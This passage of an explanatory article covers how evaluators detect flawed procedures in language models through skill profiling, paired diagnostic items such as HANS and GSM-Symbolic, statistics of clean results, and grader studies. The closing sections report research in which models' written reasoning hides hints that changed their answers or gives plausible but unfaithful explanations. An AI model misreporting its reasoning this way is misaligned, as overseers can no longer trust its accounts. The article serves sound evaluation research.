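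*SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covered 3,811 models and 9,523 questions from five benchmarks. A language model listed the skills each question needed, and a clustering program merged them into 100. Human annotators accepted 83.6% of 780 sampled skill-question pairs. When the researchers retrained their system from different random starting points, its estimates for each skill had an average correlation of 0.96 between runs. For a comparison system with unlabeled dimensions, the average correlation was about zero, and at most 0.43 after the researchers rotated the results to match as closely as possible.

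This stability is useful, but it comes from the fixed table, and a table with wrong labels could be just as stable. On items kept out of training, a model's skill estimates had an average correlation of 0.73 with its accuracy on each skill, which is better evidence than the stability. The system can also profile a new model from few items. With 20 items chosen adaptively, it predicted benchmark scores about as well as with 100 random ones.

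Neither project could identify a flawed procedure. Both used only right/wrong scores, so they had no signature errors. DINA counts false corrects as guesses, and Arda and colleagues built their system so that having more of any skill can never make a right answer less likely. The skill "solve equations" is also too broad to identify a particular mistake. An evaluator could still use a low skill estimate to choose an area, then write exposing items for it.

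### Models that mix procedures

DINA and Paulson's model both assume that a student stays in one state for the whole test, but students often don't. Tatsuoka, Birenbaum and Arnold (1989), in *On the Stability of Students' Rules of Operation for Solving Arithmetic Problems*, gave 161 eighth graders the same 32 items twice, in different orders. Students who had mastered the topic used the same rules both times, but many of the others did not.

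A language model can switch procedures too, and it is easier to study because it can answer the same question a hundred times in separate conversations without remembering its earlier answers. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and a program picks one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the program always picks the most probable piece, so repeating the question gives almost no new information. The evaluator should use the same temperature as the final product.

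If every procedure gives a different answer to an item, the evaluator can estimate how often the model uses each one by counting answers. Suppose a model answers 28 − 53 a hundred times and writes −25 in 40 cases, 25 in 45 and 35 in 15. If slips are rare, it used the correct procedure in about 40% of cases, dropped the minus sign in about 45%, and subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column in about 15%. The margin of error for the 45% is about ten percentage points.

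On 23 − 58, the last two procedures both give 35. If the model writes 35 in 60 out of 100 cases, the evaluator can divide those cases between the two procedures in the ratio 45 to 15, provided that the model uses its procedures in the same proportions on both items. With many items and procedures, a program can start with a rough estimate of each procedure's share, use Bayes' rule to divide each answer among the procedures that might have produced it, recalculate the shares, and repeat until they barely change.

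The same overall share of signature errors can come from different patterns of answers. Suppose an evaluator asks ten exposing items ten times each and gets 30 signature errors. One model might make about three on every item, while another might make ten on each of three items and none on the other seven. Taking the most common of 11 answers to each item would reduce the first model's error rate from 30% to about 8% but leave the second model's at 30%.

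The second model may have one procedure that goes wrong under a condition the evaluator hasn't noticed, rather than a random mix of procedures. It would then resemble Tatsuoka's pupils who changed method whenever they had to borrow. The evaluator should look for what the three items have in common. Asking each item in several wordings helps, because the wording itself may trigger the flawed procedure.

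### What a clean result rules out

Now suppose a model answers 20 exposing items and gets them all right. If it used the flawed procedure on a share r of such items, independently each time, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)^20. That chance falls to 5% when

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

At 95% confidence, the model could be using the flawed procedure on up to 14% of such items. Ruling out lower rates requires many more items.

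| Exposing items, all answered correctly | Highest remaining share of flawed use |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For more than about 20 items, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of items. A single signature error among 20 items would raise the limit from 14% to about 22%. Lucky right answers also raise it, but only slightly. If the flawed procedure gives the right answer 5% of the time, the limit after 20 clean items is just under 15%.

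The harm a 14% share could do depends on how often users send exposing items. Only 4.5% of the three-digit subtractions described earlier expose a borrowing-from-zero bug, so the bug would make at most about 0.6% of answers wrong. For the till that gives change from five-dollar notes, at most about 12.5% of answers would be wrong.

The calculation also requires the 20 items to be independent, and near-copies are not. A model that gets 503 − 145 right will very probably get 503 − 146 right too, because whatever led it to the correct procedure the first time is still there. If all 20 items were copies that always succeeded or failed together, they would count as one item, and a right answer would rule out only shares above 95%. Five variants of each of four problems would count as four items if the variants of a problem always succeeded or failed together, and the limit would be 53%. Bayes'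 rule is also affected, because two signature errors on near-copies are much weaker evidence than the table of probabilities suggests.

For less extreme cases, statisticians estimate how many independent answers a set is worth with

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the total number of answers, m is the number of answers per problem, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same problem. If an evaluator asks 20 problems ten times each and ρ is 0.5, the 200 answers are worth about 36. The limit is then about 8% instead of 1.5%.

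If a model makes no errors, an evaluator can't estimate ρ, because there are no failures to check for clustering. The cautious choice is then to count each family of similar items once. Sorting items into families takes care, since items that look alike may still behave differently. The four items of each type in Yamamoto's test were meant to be interchangeable, but some were slightly harder than others.

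## Writing diagnostic items for language models

A subtraction item has only two numbers to vary, so a program can generate thousands of items that expose a flawed procedure. Most questions for language models are in words, and changing one word can alter the question's answer, difficulty and familiarity together. Evaluators therefore often write items in pairs. Both the correct and the flawed procedure get the first item right, and the second item changes the first in a way that should make only the flawed procedure fail.

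| Type of change | First item | Changed item | Right answers | Flawed procedure's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small edit that changes the answer | The judge was paid by the actor. Did the actor pay the judge? | The actor was paid by the judge. Did the actor pay the judge? | Yes, no | Yes, yes (checks only that the words match) |
| Edit that leaves the answer alone | Alice has 1 brother and 6 sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? | Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters. How many sisters does each brother have? | 7, 7 | 7, 9 (adds the two numbers) |
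| Altered convention | 53 − 28 | 53 − 28 in base nine | 25, 24 | 25, 25 (always borrows ten) |
| Irrelevant information | A shop had 53 apples and sold 28. How many are left? | The same, with "Five of the apples sold were green" | 25, 25 | 25, 20 (subtracts every number) |
| Item built around a suspected shortcut | Give the middle number of 4 7 8 | Give the middle number of 7 4 8 | 7, 4 | 7, 7 (picks the second smallest) |

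The two sentences about the judge and the actor differ only in word order, which decides the answer. Linguists call such sentences a minimal pair. A minimal pair shows whether a model's answer depends on the feature that differs, but not whether the model uses that feature correctly. A model that changed its answer after any edit, like one of the artificial policies in Luo and colleagues' logic test, would also pass.

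An evaluator can expose a flawed procedure by changing details that should not affect the answer. One test question is how many sisters each of Alice's brothers has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. It adapts a template from *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026). The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also their sister. A model that adds N and M is right only when N is 1, so changing N from 1 to another number reveals the error. An evaluator can also change names, reorder sentences or reword the question. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys studies in which the order of information, equivalent rewordings and distracting details all affected models' answers.

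In base nine, each place is worth nine times the place to its right, so borrowing adds nine to a column instead of ten, and 52 − 27 is 24. A model that answers 25 has used its ordinary base-ten procedure, while one that takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column answers 35. The item 58 − 23 can serve as a control, because it needs no borrowing and gives 35 in both bases. An answer of 25 to the first item is not evidence that the model's ordinary subtraction is flawed. Items of this type are most useful when users will change the conventions, or when the evaluator suspects that the model has memorised the usual answers.

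Adding an irrelevant sentence to a problem tests how a model decides which facts to use. The item needs a paired version in which the extra sentence affects the answer, such as "The shop threw away five of the apples that were left", which makes the answer 20. Otherwise a model could pass by ignoring every extra sentence.

The last row of the table is based on a shortcut that a model described. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave models puzzles in which digits stand for colours. One puzzle asked for the colour in the middle of the input. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the rarest values, sort them and return the second smallest if there were several. This happened to give the right answer, but for the input 7 4 8 it would return 7 instead of 4. An evaluator with a bug library can write items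 for each entry in the same way, by choosing inputs on which the flawed rule gives a wrong answer.

### HANS and its three shortcuts

The best-known early example of this approach with language models is HANS, a test set by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. The models' task was to decide whether a second sentence must be true if the first one is. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models were using three shortcuts:

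- Word overlap: the second sentence follows if all its words appear in the first.
- Subsequence: it follows if it appears in the first as an unbroken run of words.
- Constituent: it follows if it is a complete grammatical part of the first, such as a clause.

They suspected this because, in the models' training set, MNLI, the word-overlap shortcut gave the right label for 2,158 examples and the wrong one for only 261. About half of those 261 had a negation in only the first sentence, so a model could label them correctly with another shortcut based on the word "not".

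For each of three shortcuts, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates on which the shortcut gives the right answer and five on which it fails. The template "The [noun] near the [noun] [verb]", for example, produces the sentence "The doctor near the actor danced" and the false conclusion "The actor danced". A program filled each template with 1,000 combinations of words, producing 30,000 items.

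BERT, a leading language model at the time, scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. Its results on HANS were very uneven.

| Shortcut | Example on which it fails | BERT's accuracy where the shortcut is right | BERT's accuracy where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
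| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

Three other models scored between 1% and 11% on items where the shortcuts fail. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%, so scores this low mean that the models were answering systematically. They also can't have been answering "follows" to every item, because they did well on ordinary items.

The items can partly tell the three shortcuts apart. In the word-overlap items, the second sentence never appears as an unbroken run in the first, so a model that used only the subsequence shortcut would get them right. BERT mostly got them wrong, so it must have been using something close to the broader word-overlap rule. It didn't follow that rule exactly, however. BERT scored 0% when the subject and object changed places, but 39% on items such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists",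 which doesn't imply that the presidents saw the tourists. A strict word-overlap rule would score 0% on both kinds of item.

McCoy and colleagues also tried to rule out other explanations. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, so that a model couldn't reject a conclusion just because it was implausible. When an item depended on how a particular verb behaves, they used only verbs that appeared in each relevant construction at least 50 times in the training set. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of the items. Online workers averaged only 76%, but they did about equally well whether the shortcuts gave the right answer (75%) or the wrong one (77%), so difficulty alone doesn't explain the models' lopsided scores. BERT scored almost 100% on HANS after training on similar examples, so it could also learn the task.

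### Contrast sets, counterfactual tasks and GSM-Symbolic

HANS items come from templates and sound stilted. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Artzi and colleagues had experts on ten existing datasets edit real test items by hand, making small changes that usually altered the right answer. An original and its edited versions form a contrast set. Models' accuracy was up to 25 percentage points lower on the edited items than on the originals. Item writers don't have to guess the shortcut in advance, but because the edits don't target a particular shortcut, a wrong answer often doesn't reveal which one the model used.

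Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered the conventions of eleven tasks, for example by asking models to add in base nine or to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. Models did much worse than under the usual conventions, though often better than chance. The researchers also asked simple questions to check that a model had understood the new convention, and any test of this type needs such a check.

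GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 primary-school word problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, so that each problem could yield many versions. Models' scores varied between versions and fell when the numbers changed. Adding a statement that seemed relevant but had no bearing on the answer reduced accuracy by up to 65%.

Nezhurina and colleagues found even larger swings with the question about Alice. They gave GPT-4 four versions that differed only in the numbers, asking each version 60 times with each of three prompt wordings. With all three wordings, GPT-4 was almost always right on one version and almost always wrong on another. Slips would affect all four versions, so the particular numbers must have mattered. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, did better on average, but their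 accuracy still varied strongly between versions.

### Correct grids from unintended rules

Beger and colleagues used puzzles from ConceptARC, a set of 480 items about simple ideas such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom". Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. The researchers asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for the rule behind the change as well as the finished grid. Human raters then judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or one that didn't fit them.

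| | Correct grids | Share of these with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 19% |
| People | 73% | 7% |

The model figures are for grids written as digits, with Python available. On accuracy alone, o3 appeared slightly better than people, but about 99 of its 363 correct grids came with a rule that the designers hadn't intended or that didn't fit the examples. The human figure of 7% may be too low because raters couldn't classify 19% of people's rules. Excluding those rules raises the figure to about 9%. People also saw coloured pictures, so they couldn't use the digits as a shortcut.

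A few examples always fit more than one rule, so a rule the puzzle's designer didn't intend isn't necessarily flawed for that puzzle. It becomes a problem when new examples lack the accidental feature it relies on. In one puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape by its low density, meaning its colour filled little of the rectangle around it. Beger and colleagues noted that this rule would work on all the puzzle's test grids. To expose it, an evaluator would have to draw a new grid in which the bottom shape is dense.

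The written rules matched the models' own grids in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked. A matching rule is a good source of suspected shortcuts, but the match doesn't prove that the model used that rule to produce the grid. The rules also weren't stable. When the researchers ran 48 of the items three times each, a model's rule received the same classification all three times in only about 55% of cases.

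The reverse error appeared when the models were given pictures. In that format, o3 produced a correct grid for only 29% of items but stated the intended rule for 40%. Its score was low partly because it misread the pictures and partly because it misapplied the rule, so a wrong grid was not good evidence of a wrong rule.

### What current models do when items vary

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) measures how consistently the newest models answer easy questions. It has 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture are not steaming. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that need the same skill but may have different answers. Each of 18 models tried every question six times, without tools.

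On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Under a stricter score, a model got credit for a family of four questions only if it answered every question correctly on all four tries. On this score, the same five averaged 86%, with results from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Some of this fall comes from random errors adding up over repeated tries. A model that was right 97.8% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get 16 answers in a row right only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra had the same single-try score but did so 92.4% of the time, because its errors were concentrated. It nearly always failed on about 2% of the questions and nearly always succeeded on the rest. A flawed procedure would produce recurring errors like these, but so would a picture that the model keeps misreading.

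The details suggest that misreading explains the wrong answers better than a flawed procedure does. Kelly and colleagues used another model to sort the wrong answers by cause, and it attributed 73% of them to errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a position. If a flawed procedure affected a whole family of questions, a model that failed one should often fail the others, but failing one only weakly predicted failing the rest. The clearest evidence of a shortcut comes from the 8% of wrong answers in which a model accepted a false premise or gave the familiar answer to an altered version of a well-known puzzle, which is the error a shortcut would produce there.

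Results from 2023 and 2024 models poorly predict how the newest models do on simple text questions. In the question families that test calculation and following rules, GPT-6.2 Astra met the strict standard 98% of the time.

Consistency is much lower when a model has to work out the rule for itself. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each, compared with three in the original set. They tested only open-weight models, and the best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid for 93% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23%. A model that had found only part of a rule would produce this pattern, because some grids wouldn't expose the missing part. Copying errors would also contribute, since a single wrong cell makes a grid wrong.

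Another approach is to ask a model to use the same rule in several ways. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, started from 400 public puzzles of the same type, known as ARC-AGI-1. Besides the usual task, a model had to do five things:

- write the rule as a program
- judge whether five pairs of grids follow it
- invent a new pair that does
- repair a pair that doesn't
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

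Some of the faulty pairs came from the program for the correct rule with a step or part of an expression deleted. This produces wrong grids that look plausible, and it is the same idea as deriving bugs by deleting steps from the correct subtraction procedure.

Five models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 63% and 89% on the usual task. They passed all five additional tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles, a fall of 25 to 52 percentage points. Here too, part of the fall comes from requiring a model to pass every test, because a model with an independent 90% chance of passing each one would pass all five only 59% of the time. The results also varied between runs. GPT-5.4 passed 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in the other, but only 146 in both, so one run isn't enough to determine which rules a model has mastered.

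### Other explanations for a wrong answer

A lower score on changed items can have many causes, and each needs its own control.

**The changed item may be harder.** Nezhurina and colleagues checked for this by keeping the sentence about Alice's family and asking easier questions about it. "How many siblings does Alice have?" requires adding the numbers of brothers and sisters, and "How many girls are there in total?" requires counting Alice as a girl. The models answered these reliably, so they could handle the language and the arithmetic but had trouble combining those steps in the original question.

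Human judgements of difficulty can't replace such controls, which have to show that the model being tested can do the other steps. Kelly and colleagues found that the types of question people got wrong most often tended to be the ones models got right (rank correlation −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved.

**A model may do worse on a changed item because the item is unfamiliar.** In a small follow-up to the ConceptARC study, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "?". The puzzles' logic stayed the same, but GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77% and 81% in two runs with digits to 63% and 67% with symbols. The researchers concluded that the model had become too closely fitted to the digits and might be using their numerical order. But the model might also just be worse at reading grids of punctuation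 marks.

An evaluator could separate these explanations by keeping the digits and changing which colour each one stands for. The grids would look as familiar as before. A procedure that relies on numerical order would give a predictable wrong answer, while one that uses the digits only as labels would give the same answer, written in the new code.

**The item may be ambiguous.** The question about Alice assumes that all the children have the same parents. When a puzzle gives only a few examples, a generator can also broaden the rule beyond what a solver could reasonably infer. Beger and colleagues describe a puzzle with three-by-three grids in which the position of a grey cell determines the colour of its row. An earlier generator extended this rule to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions, which is consistent with the examples but not suggested by them.

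Even carefully written items can be flawed. Kelly and colleagues checked that people could solve the original question in each of 251 families, but a later audit still removed 115 families for ambiguity, wrong answer keys, variants that changed the task, or grading problems. Some of these faults would have looked like model failures.

**The answer key may be wrong.** Mondorf and colleagues found an inconsistent rule or ambiguous examples in 6.2% of their generated puzzles and corrected those puzzles by hand. One puzzle in the original 2023 ConceptARC had a misplaced cell in an example. If a flawed procedure affects 5% of a model's answers, an answer key with errors in 6% of items could hide the flaw or make it look twice as common.

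An item is worth rechecking when several unrelated models give it the same "wrong" answer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant in one family, with 78 failures in 108 attempts. The other three questions in the family produced only 11 failures combined. The variant had passed the audit, so it may well contain a detail that models consistently miss, but that much agreement is also a reason to check the answer key.

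**The items may be in the training data.** If the data include the original item but not the changed one, the fall in the model's score measures memory. If they include the changed items too, the model may pass them without a better procedure. This happens easily. When Nezhurina and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions about Alice, its accuracy went from zero to high across the numerical versions.

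Eight models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023, and 31% on new puzzles by Mondorf and colleagues. The researchers couldn't rule out that the models had trained on the old puzzles, but the new ones may also be harder. For instance, the new puzzles show counts as stripes laid over the grid instead of as separate bars. A fairer comparison would use newly written puzzles for both versions, so that models can't rely on memory for either.

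Kelly and colleagues chose their questions in a way that can exaggerate models' failures. They kept a question only if at least one of a panel of models got it wrong at least once. That is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the failure rate on such questions is a poor guide to the failure rate in everyday use. It also makes the panel models look worse than they are, since some of their failures were one-off slips. Sixteen of the 18 models in the main results appeared after the questions were written, so they avoid this second problem, but their failure rates are still a poor guide to everyday use.

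### Using signature errors with matched controls

Two models with the same fall in accuracy can have different faults. Suppose an evaluator writes 50 problems like the apple problem, each in three versions with new numbers and settings, and gets these results.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right with no extra sentence | 49 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Right with "Some of the apples sold were green" | 48 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
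| Right with "Five of the apples sold were green" | 34 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Errors on the last version that subtract the five | 14 of 16 | 2 of 16 |

Both models drop from 49 to 34 when the extra sentence contains a number. Model B does almost as badly when the sentence contains no number, and its wrong answers follow no pattern, so it seems to do worse whenever a problem gets longer. Model A handles longer problems well, fails only when there is an unneeded number, and nearly always makes the predicted mistake. Model A's results are much stronger evidence of a flawed procedure, though the model uses it on only some of the problems.

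Model A may subtract every number it finds, or it may mistake the five green apples for a further sale. Both procedures give 20 for the original example, so the evaluator can't yet tell them apart. Changing the wording to "Five of the apples left were green" would distinguish them. A model that subtracts every number would still answer 20, while one that had misread the green apples as a sale would correctly answer 25.

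## Checking the written reasoning behind correct answers

The evaluator could also have read Model A's written steps. If the model wrote "the shop sold 28 apples and then five green ones", it had misread the green apples as a further sale. Written steps can reveal a flaw even when the final answer is right.

School examiners often give one mark for the right answer and another for a valid method. But the working doesn't always show which method a pupil used. On 58 − 23, a pupil with the smaller-from-larger bug writes the same working as one who subtracts correctly. The two differ only in why they took those steps, so some tests use two-part items, which ask for an answer and then a reason. A pupil who says that 0.62 is larger than 0.45 "because 62 is more than 45" has the right answer but is probably using the "longer is larger" rule.

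### How well graders find flawed reasoning

Imran and Bulathwela studied pupils' responses to two-part questions on Eedi, a mathematics platform. They use the term "correct answer trap" for a grader's failure to notice flawed reasoning behind a correct answer.

T5 and BERT, two small language models trained on responses that people had marked, both recognised nearly every wrong answer but found fewer than 58% of the 61 correct answers with flawed explanations in the test set. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model without this training, found 84% of them and wrongly flagged 6% of the sound explanations. Two Llama models found about as many as Gemini but wrongly flagged 32% and 45% of the sound explanations.

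Flaws in solutions written by models can also be harder to detect when the final answer is right. When Gemini graded 400 flawed solutions to competition problems, it detected the flaw in 93.5% of those with a wrong final answer and 83% of those with a right one.

In a second study, *The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) gave two general-purpose models a mark scheme describing the expected method. The models could also answer "needs clarification" when an explanation was too brief to judge. The table covers only correct answers, and its counts are calculated from the published percentages.

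| Grader | Flawed cases found, of 61 | Sound cases wrongly flagged, of 2,221 | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 35 | about 16 | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43 | about 198 | 18% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51 | about 400 | 11% |

Gemma found the most flawed cases, yet about eight of its alarms were false for each one that was right. The reason is the base rate, the share of cases that are flawed to begin with. If π is the base rate, d the share of flawed cases a grader finds and f the share of sound cases it wrongly flags, then

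share of alarms that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Flawed cases were 1.6% of all responses, or 2.7% of the correct ones. With π = 0.027, d = 0.84 and f = 0.18, the formula gives 11% as the share of alarms that are right. At the same detection rate, f would have to fall from 18% to about 2.3% for half the alarms to be right.

Imran and Bulathwela concluded that automatic screening can't work on its own at any foreseeable accuracy. BERT's results don't quite fit that conclusion, because most of the cases it flagged were flawed, although it missed 26 of the 61 flawed cases. But BERT had trained on other pupils' responses to the same questions and might do much worse on new questions.

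For Gemini, the first study reports 4.3 false alarms per flawed case found. That figure includes alarms on wrong answers, which could be caught with an answer key anyway. Among correct answers only, the figure is about 2.6.

An evaluator can also raise the base rate of flawed reasoning by grading only items where a known flawed procedure gives the right answer. If 20% of the correct answers had flawed reasoning, 54% of Gemma's alarms would be right, even if the grader were no better.

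### Rewriting an item that hides a flaw

Changing the item is often easier than improving the grader. Two Eedi questions, (−8) − (−5) and A/10 = 9/15, produced most of the flawed correct answers. Both test a procedure, but the other procedural questions had no more of these cases than the conceptual ones, so the problem came from the particular numbers.

The correct answer to (−a) − (−b) is b − a, so the flawed rule of subtracting the smaller size from the larger and writing a minus sign is right whenever a is larger than b. If the numbers in the first question are swapped to make (−5) − (−8), the rule gives −3, but the correct answer is 3.

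The new item misses a different flaw, because a pupil who ignores the signs and subtracts the smaller number from the larger still gets the correct answer, 3. When a and b differ, the correct answer is always the difference between them with either a plus or a minus sign, so on any item of this form, one of the two flawed rules gives the correct answer. The evaluator therefore needs to test a and b in both orders.

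The answer to A/10 = 9/15 is 6, and some pupils got it by subtracting 3 from 9. Changing the right-hand side to 12/15 exposes this method, because the answer becomes 8 but subtracting 3 from 12 gives 9. Other pupils cross-multiplied without understanding proportion. Changing the numbers won't expose them, because cross-multiplication always works on such equations, but a problem in which the quantities aren't proportional can. Suppose Ana and Ben run at the same speed, but Ben started first and had run 15 laps when Ana had run 5. When Ana has run 10, Ben has run 20, but a pupil who cross-multiplies will say 30.

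Language models' solutions contain similar coincidences. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts flawed solutions with right answers into several kinds, including "miracle steps", in which the right expression appears without a derivation. For three of these kinds, the table gives an example of an item that would expose the flaw.

| Flaw | Item that hides it | Item that exposes it |
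|---|---|---|
| Gets x = −5 instead of x = 5 | Find the absolute value of x | Find x |
| Divides by x without checking whether x could be zero | Find the positive solution of x² = 2x | Find all solutions of x² = 2x |
| Writes a memorised answer after steps that don't lead to it | The published problem | The same problem with new numbers |

### Graders that work out the answer themselves

A grader can also get right results by a flawed method. It can solve the problem itself, see that the answers match and approve the solution without checking the steps. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset to expose this, Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning, with 1,001 solutions to mathematics problems that all have the right answer but defective reasoning.

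The researchers started from sound solutions and made each one flawed in one of four ways. They removed a fact from the question, so that it seemed made up when the solution used it; shuffled the steps; deleted an essential step; or had a language model replace the argument with a circular one. Nine models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, with instructions and examples explaining that such flaws should lower the grade. The researchers counted any grade below 3 as detecting the flaw.

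| Grader | Flawed solutions noticed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 52% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83% |
| People | 75% |

Each of the nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the problems. When a flawed solution also had a wrong answer, they detected the flaw at least 97% of the time. The 195 people solved 81% of their problems, so their grading was only slightly worse than their solving. However, they worked on a smaller, easier set of problems. They also marked down 17% of the sound solutions, compared with less than 10% for every model, so some of their success may reflect harsher marking.

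Sun and colleagues examined the models' written reasoning and found that the models often solved the problem first and then compared answers. Some of the reasoning mentioned an oddity and gave a made-up justification for it. This evidence is fairly weak because a language model sorted the reasoning, and it agreed with human readers on only about three-quarters of a sample.

A second experiment is more convincing. The researchers took flawed solutions that four open models had approved and added 1 to each final answer without changing the steps. The models then rejected between 50% and 87% of these solutions, so their earlier approval must have depended partly on the answer. The new answer is itself an error, though, so a rejection doesn't mean that the model had found the original flaw.

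Models built to judge solutions had the same weakness. Sun and colleagues tested four, including three that check a solution step by step, and found that the models detected only 42% to 68% of the flawed solutions.

A low score on this dataset doesn't directly measure how often a grader would miss a bug, since a solution with shuffled or missing steps may come from a correct procedure. In one problem, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip and stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The spoiled solution says that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then that the stops are 25 miles apart. DeepSeek R1 assumed that the writer had subtracted the 15 without writing it down, as many teachers would. People did little better than chance on missing steps. But filling gaps with the correct method is risky when the evaluator is looking for flawed procedures, because the grader may credit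 a model with a step it never took.

### Whether the written steps produced the answer

Even a perfect grader can judge only the reasoning a model writes down, which researchers call its chain of thought. They call it faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one was unfaithful, because it had used a different method.

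A common test of faithfulness adds a hint to the question, such as a note that an expert favours option C. If the hint changes the model's answer, the written reasoning should mention it. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on twelve open-weight reasoning models and found that the rate varied from 40% to 90%.

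Using keyword counts, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87% of the models' reasoning texts but only 29% of the answers that followed. An evaluator should therefore read the reasoning instead of the explanation that accompanies the answer. But according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw reasoning, so outsiders may see only a summary.

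Models also give unfaithful reasons when the prompt contains no hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports that models asked "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" in separate conversations sometimes said yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unfaithful on 16% of question pairs and DeepSeek R1 on 5%.

A grader can also make the opposite error and judge a sound procedure to be flawed because the written reasoning contains a mistake. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that a model may write a wrong step, silently correct it later, and still give the right answer.

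It is also hard to tell from the text which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted small Qwen models 50 times from each point in their reasoning and recorded how often they reached the same final answer. In one geometry solution, two sentences each began a check for mistakes. One made no difference, while the other led to the discovery of a sign error and raised the probability of the final answer from 52% to 94%. Language models reading the text were poor at identifying the steps that mattered. Extra training helped a lot for solutions with wrong answers but much less for those with right answers, which are the ones an evaluator looking for false corrects examines.

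Researchers disagree about what written reasoning does for a model. In the Quanta article, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati compares it to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the words hardly matter. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that the company's model reasons as a human would. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) gives Kambhampati some support. In its tests, removing one sentence at a time from the reasoning changed fewer than 18% of answers for most general-purpose models. But the tasks included school word problems and judging the tone of short texts, and strong models may not need written reasoning for these. Removing a sentence may also change nothing because another sentence repeats it.

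The best reply to these doubts is that models can't do some tasks without writing down the steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in 2025 by giving models mathematics problems they couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were puzzles that the models could solve only in writing. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* reports that in only three of 21,272 runs with such clues did the model plausibly hide both the steps and its use of the clue. In many runs the model never mentioned the clue but did write out the calculation that deciphered it, which is what an evaluator needs to see. The researchers had prompted the models to rely on the clues, so models may reveal less in their ordinary reasoning.

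*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) also found that written steps matter more on harder tasks. Jia and Mu took reasoning that had led to a right answer, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. Gemma-2-9B, a small model from 2024, followed the altered step to a wrong answer in 4% of cases on school word problems, 22% on general-knowledge questions and 41% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. In the other cases, it ignored the change or corrected it.

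An evaluator can check whether a model needs its written steps by asking for the answer alone. If accuracy hardly changes, the steps are weak evidence about the model's procedure. This would probably happen with a strong model on 53 − 28. The steps are much better evidence when accuracy falls sharply without them, but the model may still leave out parts it can do without writing, such as deciding which numbers in a word problem to subtract.

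### How students' explanations compare

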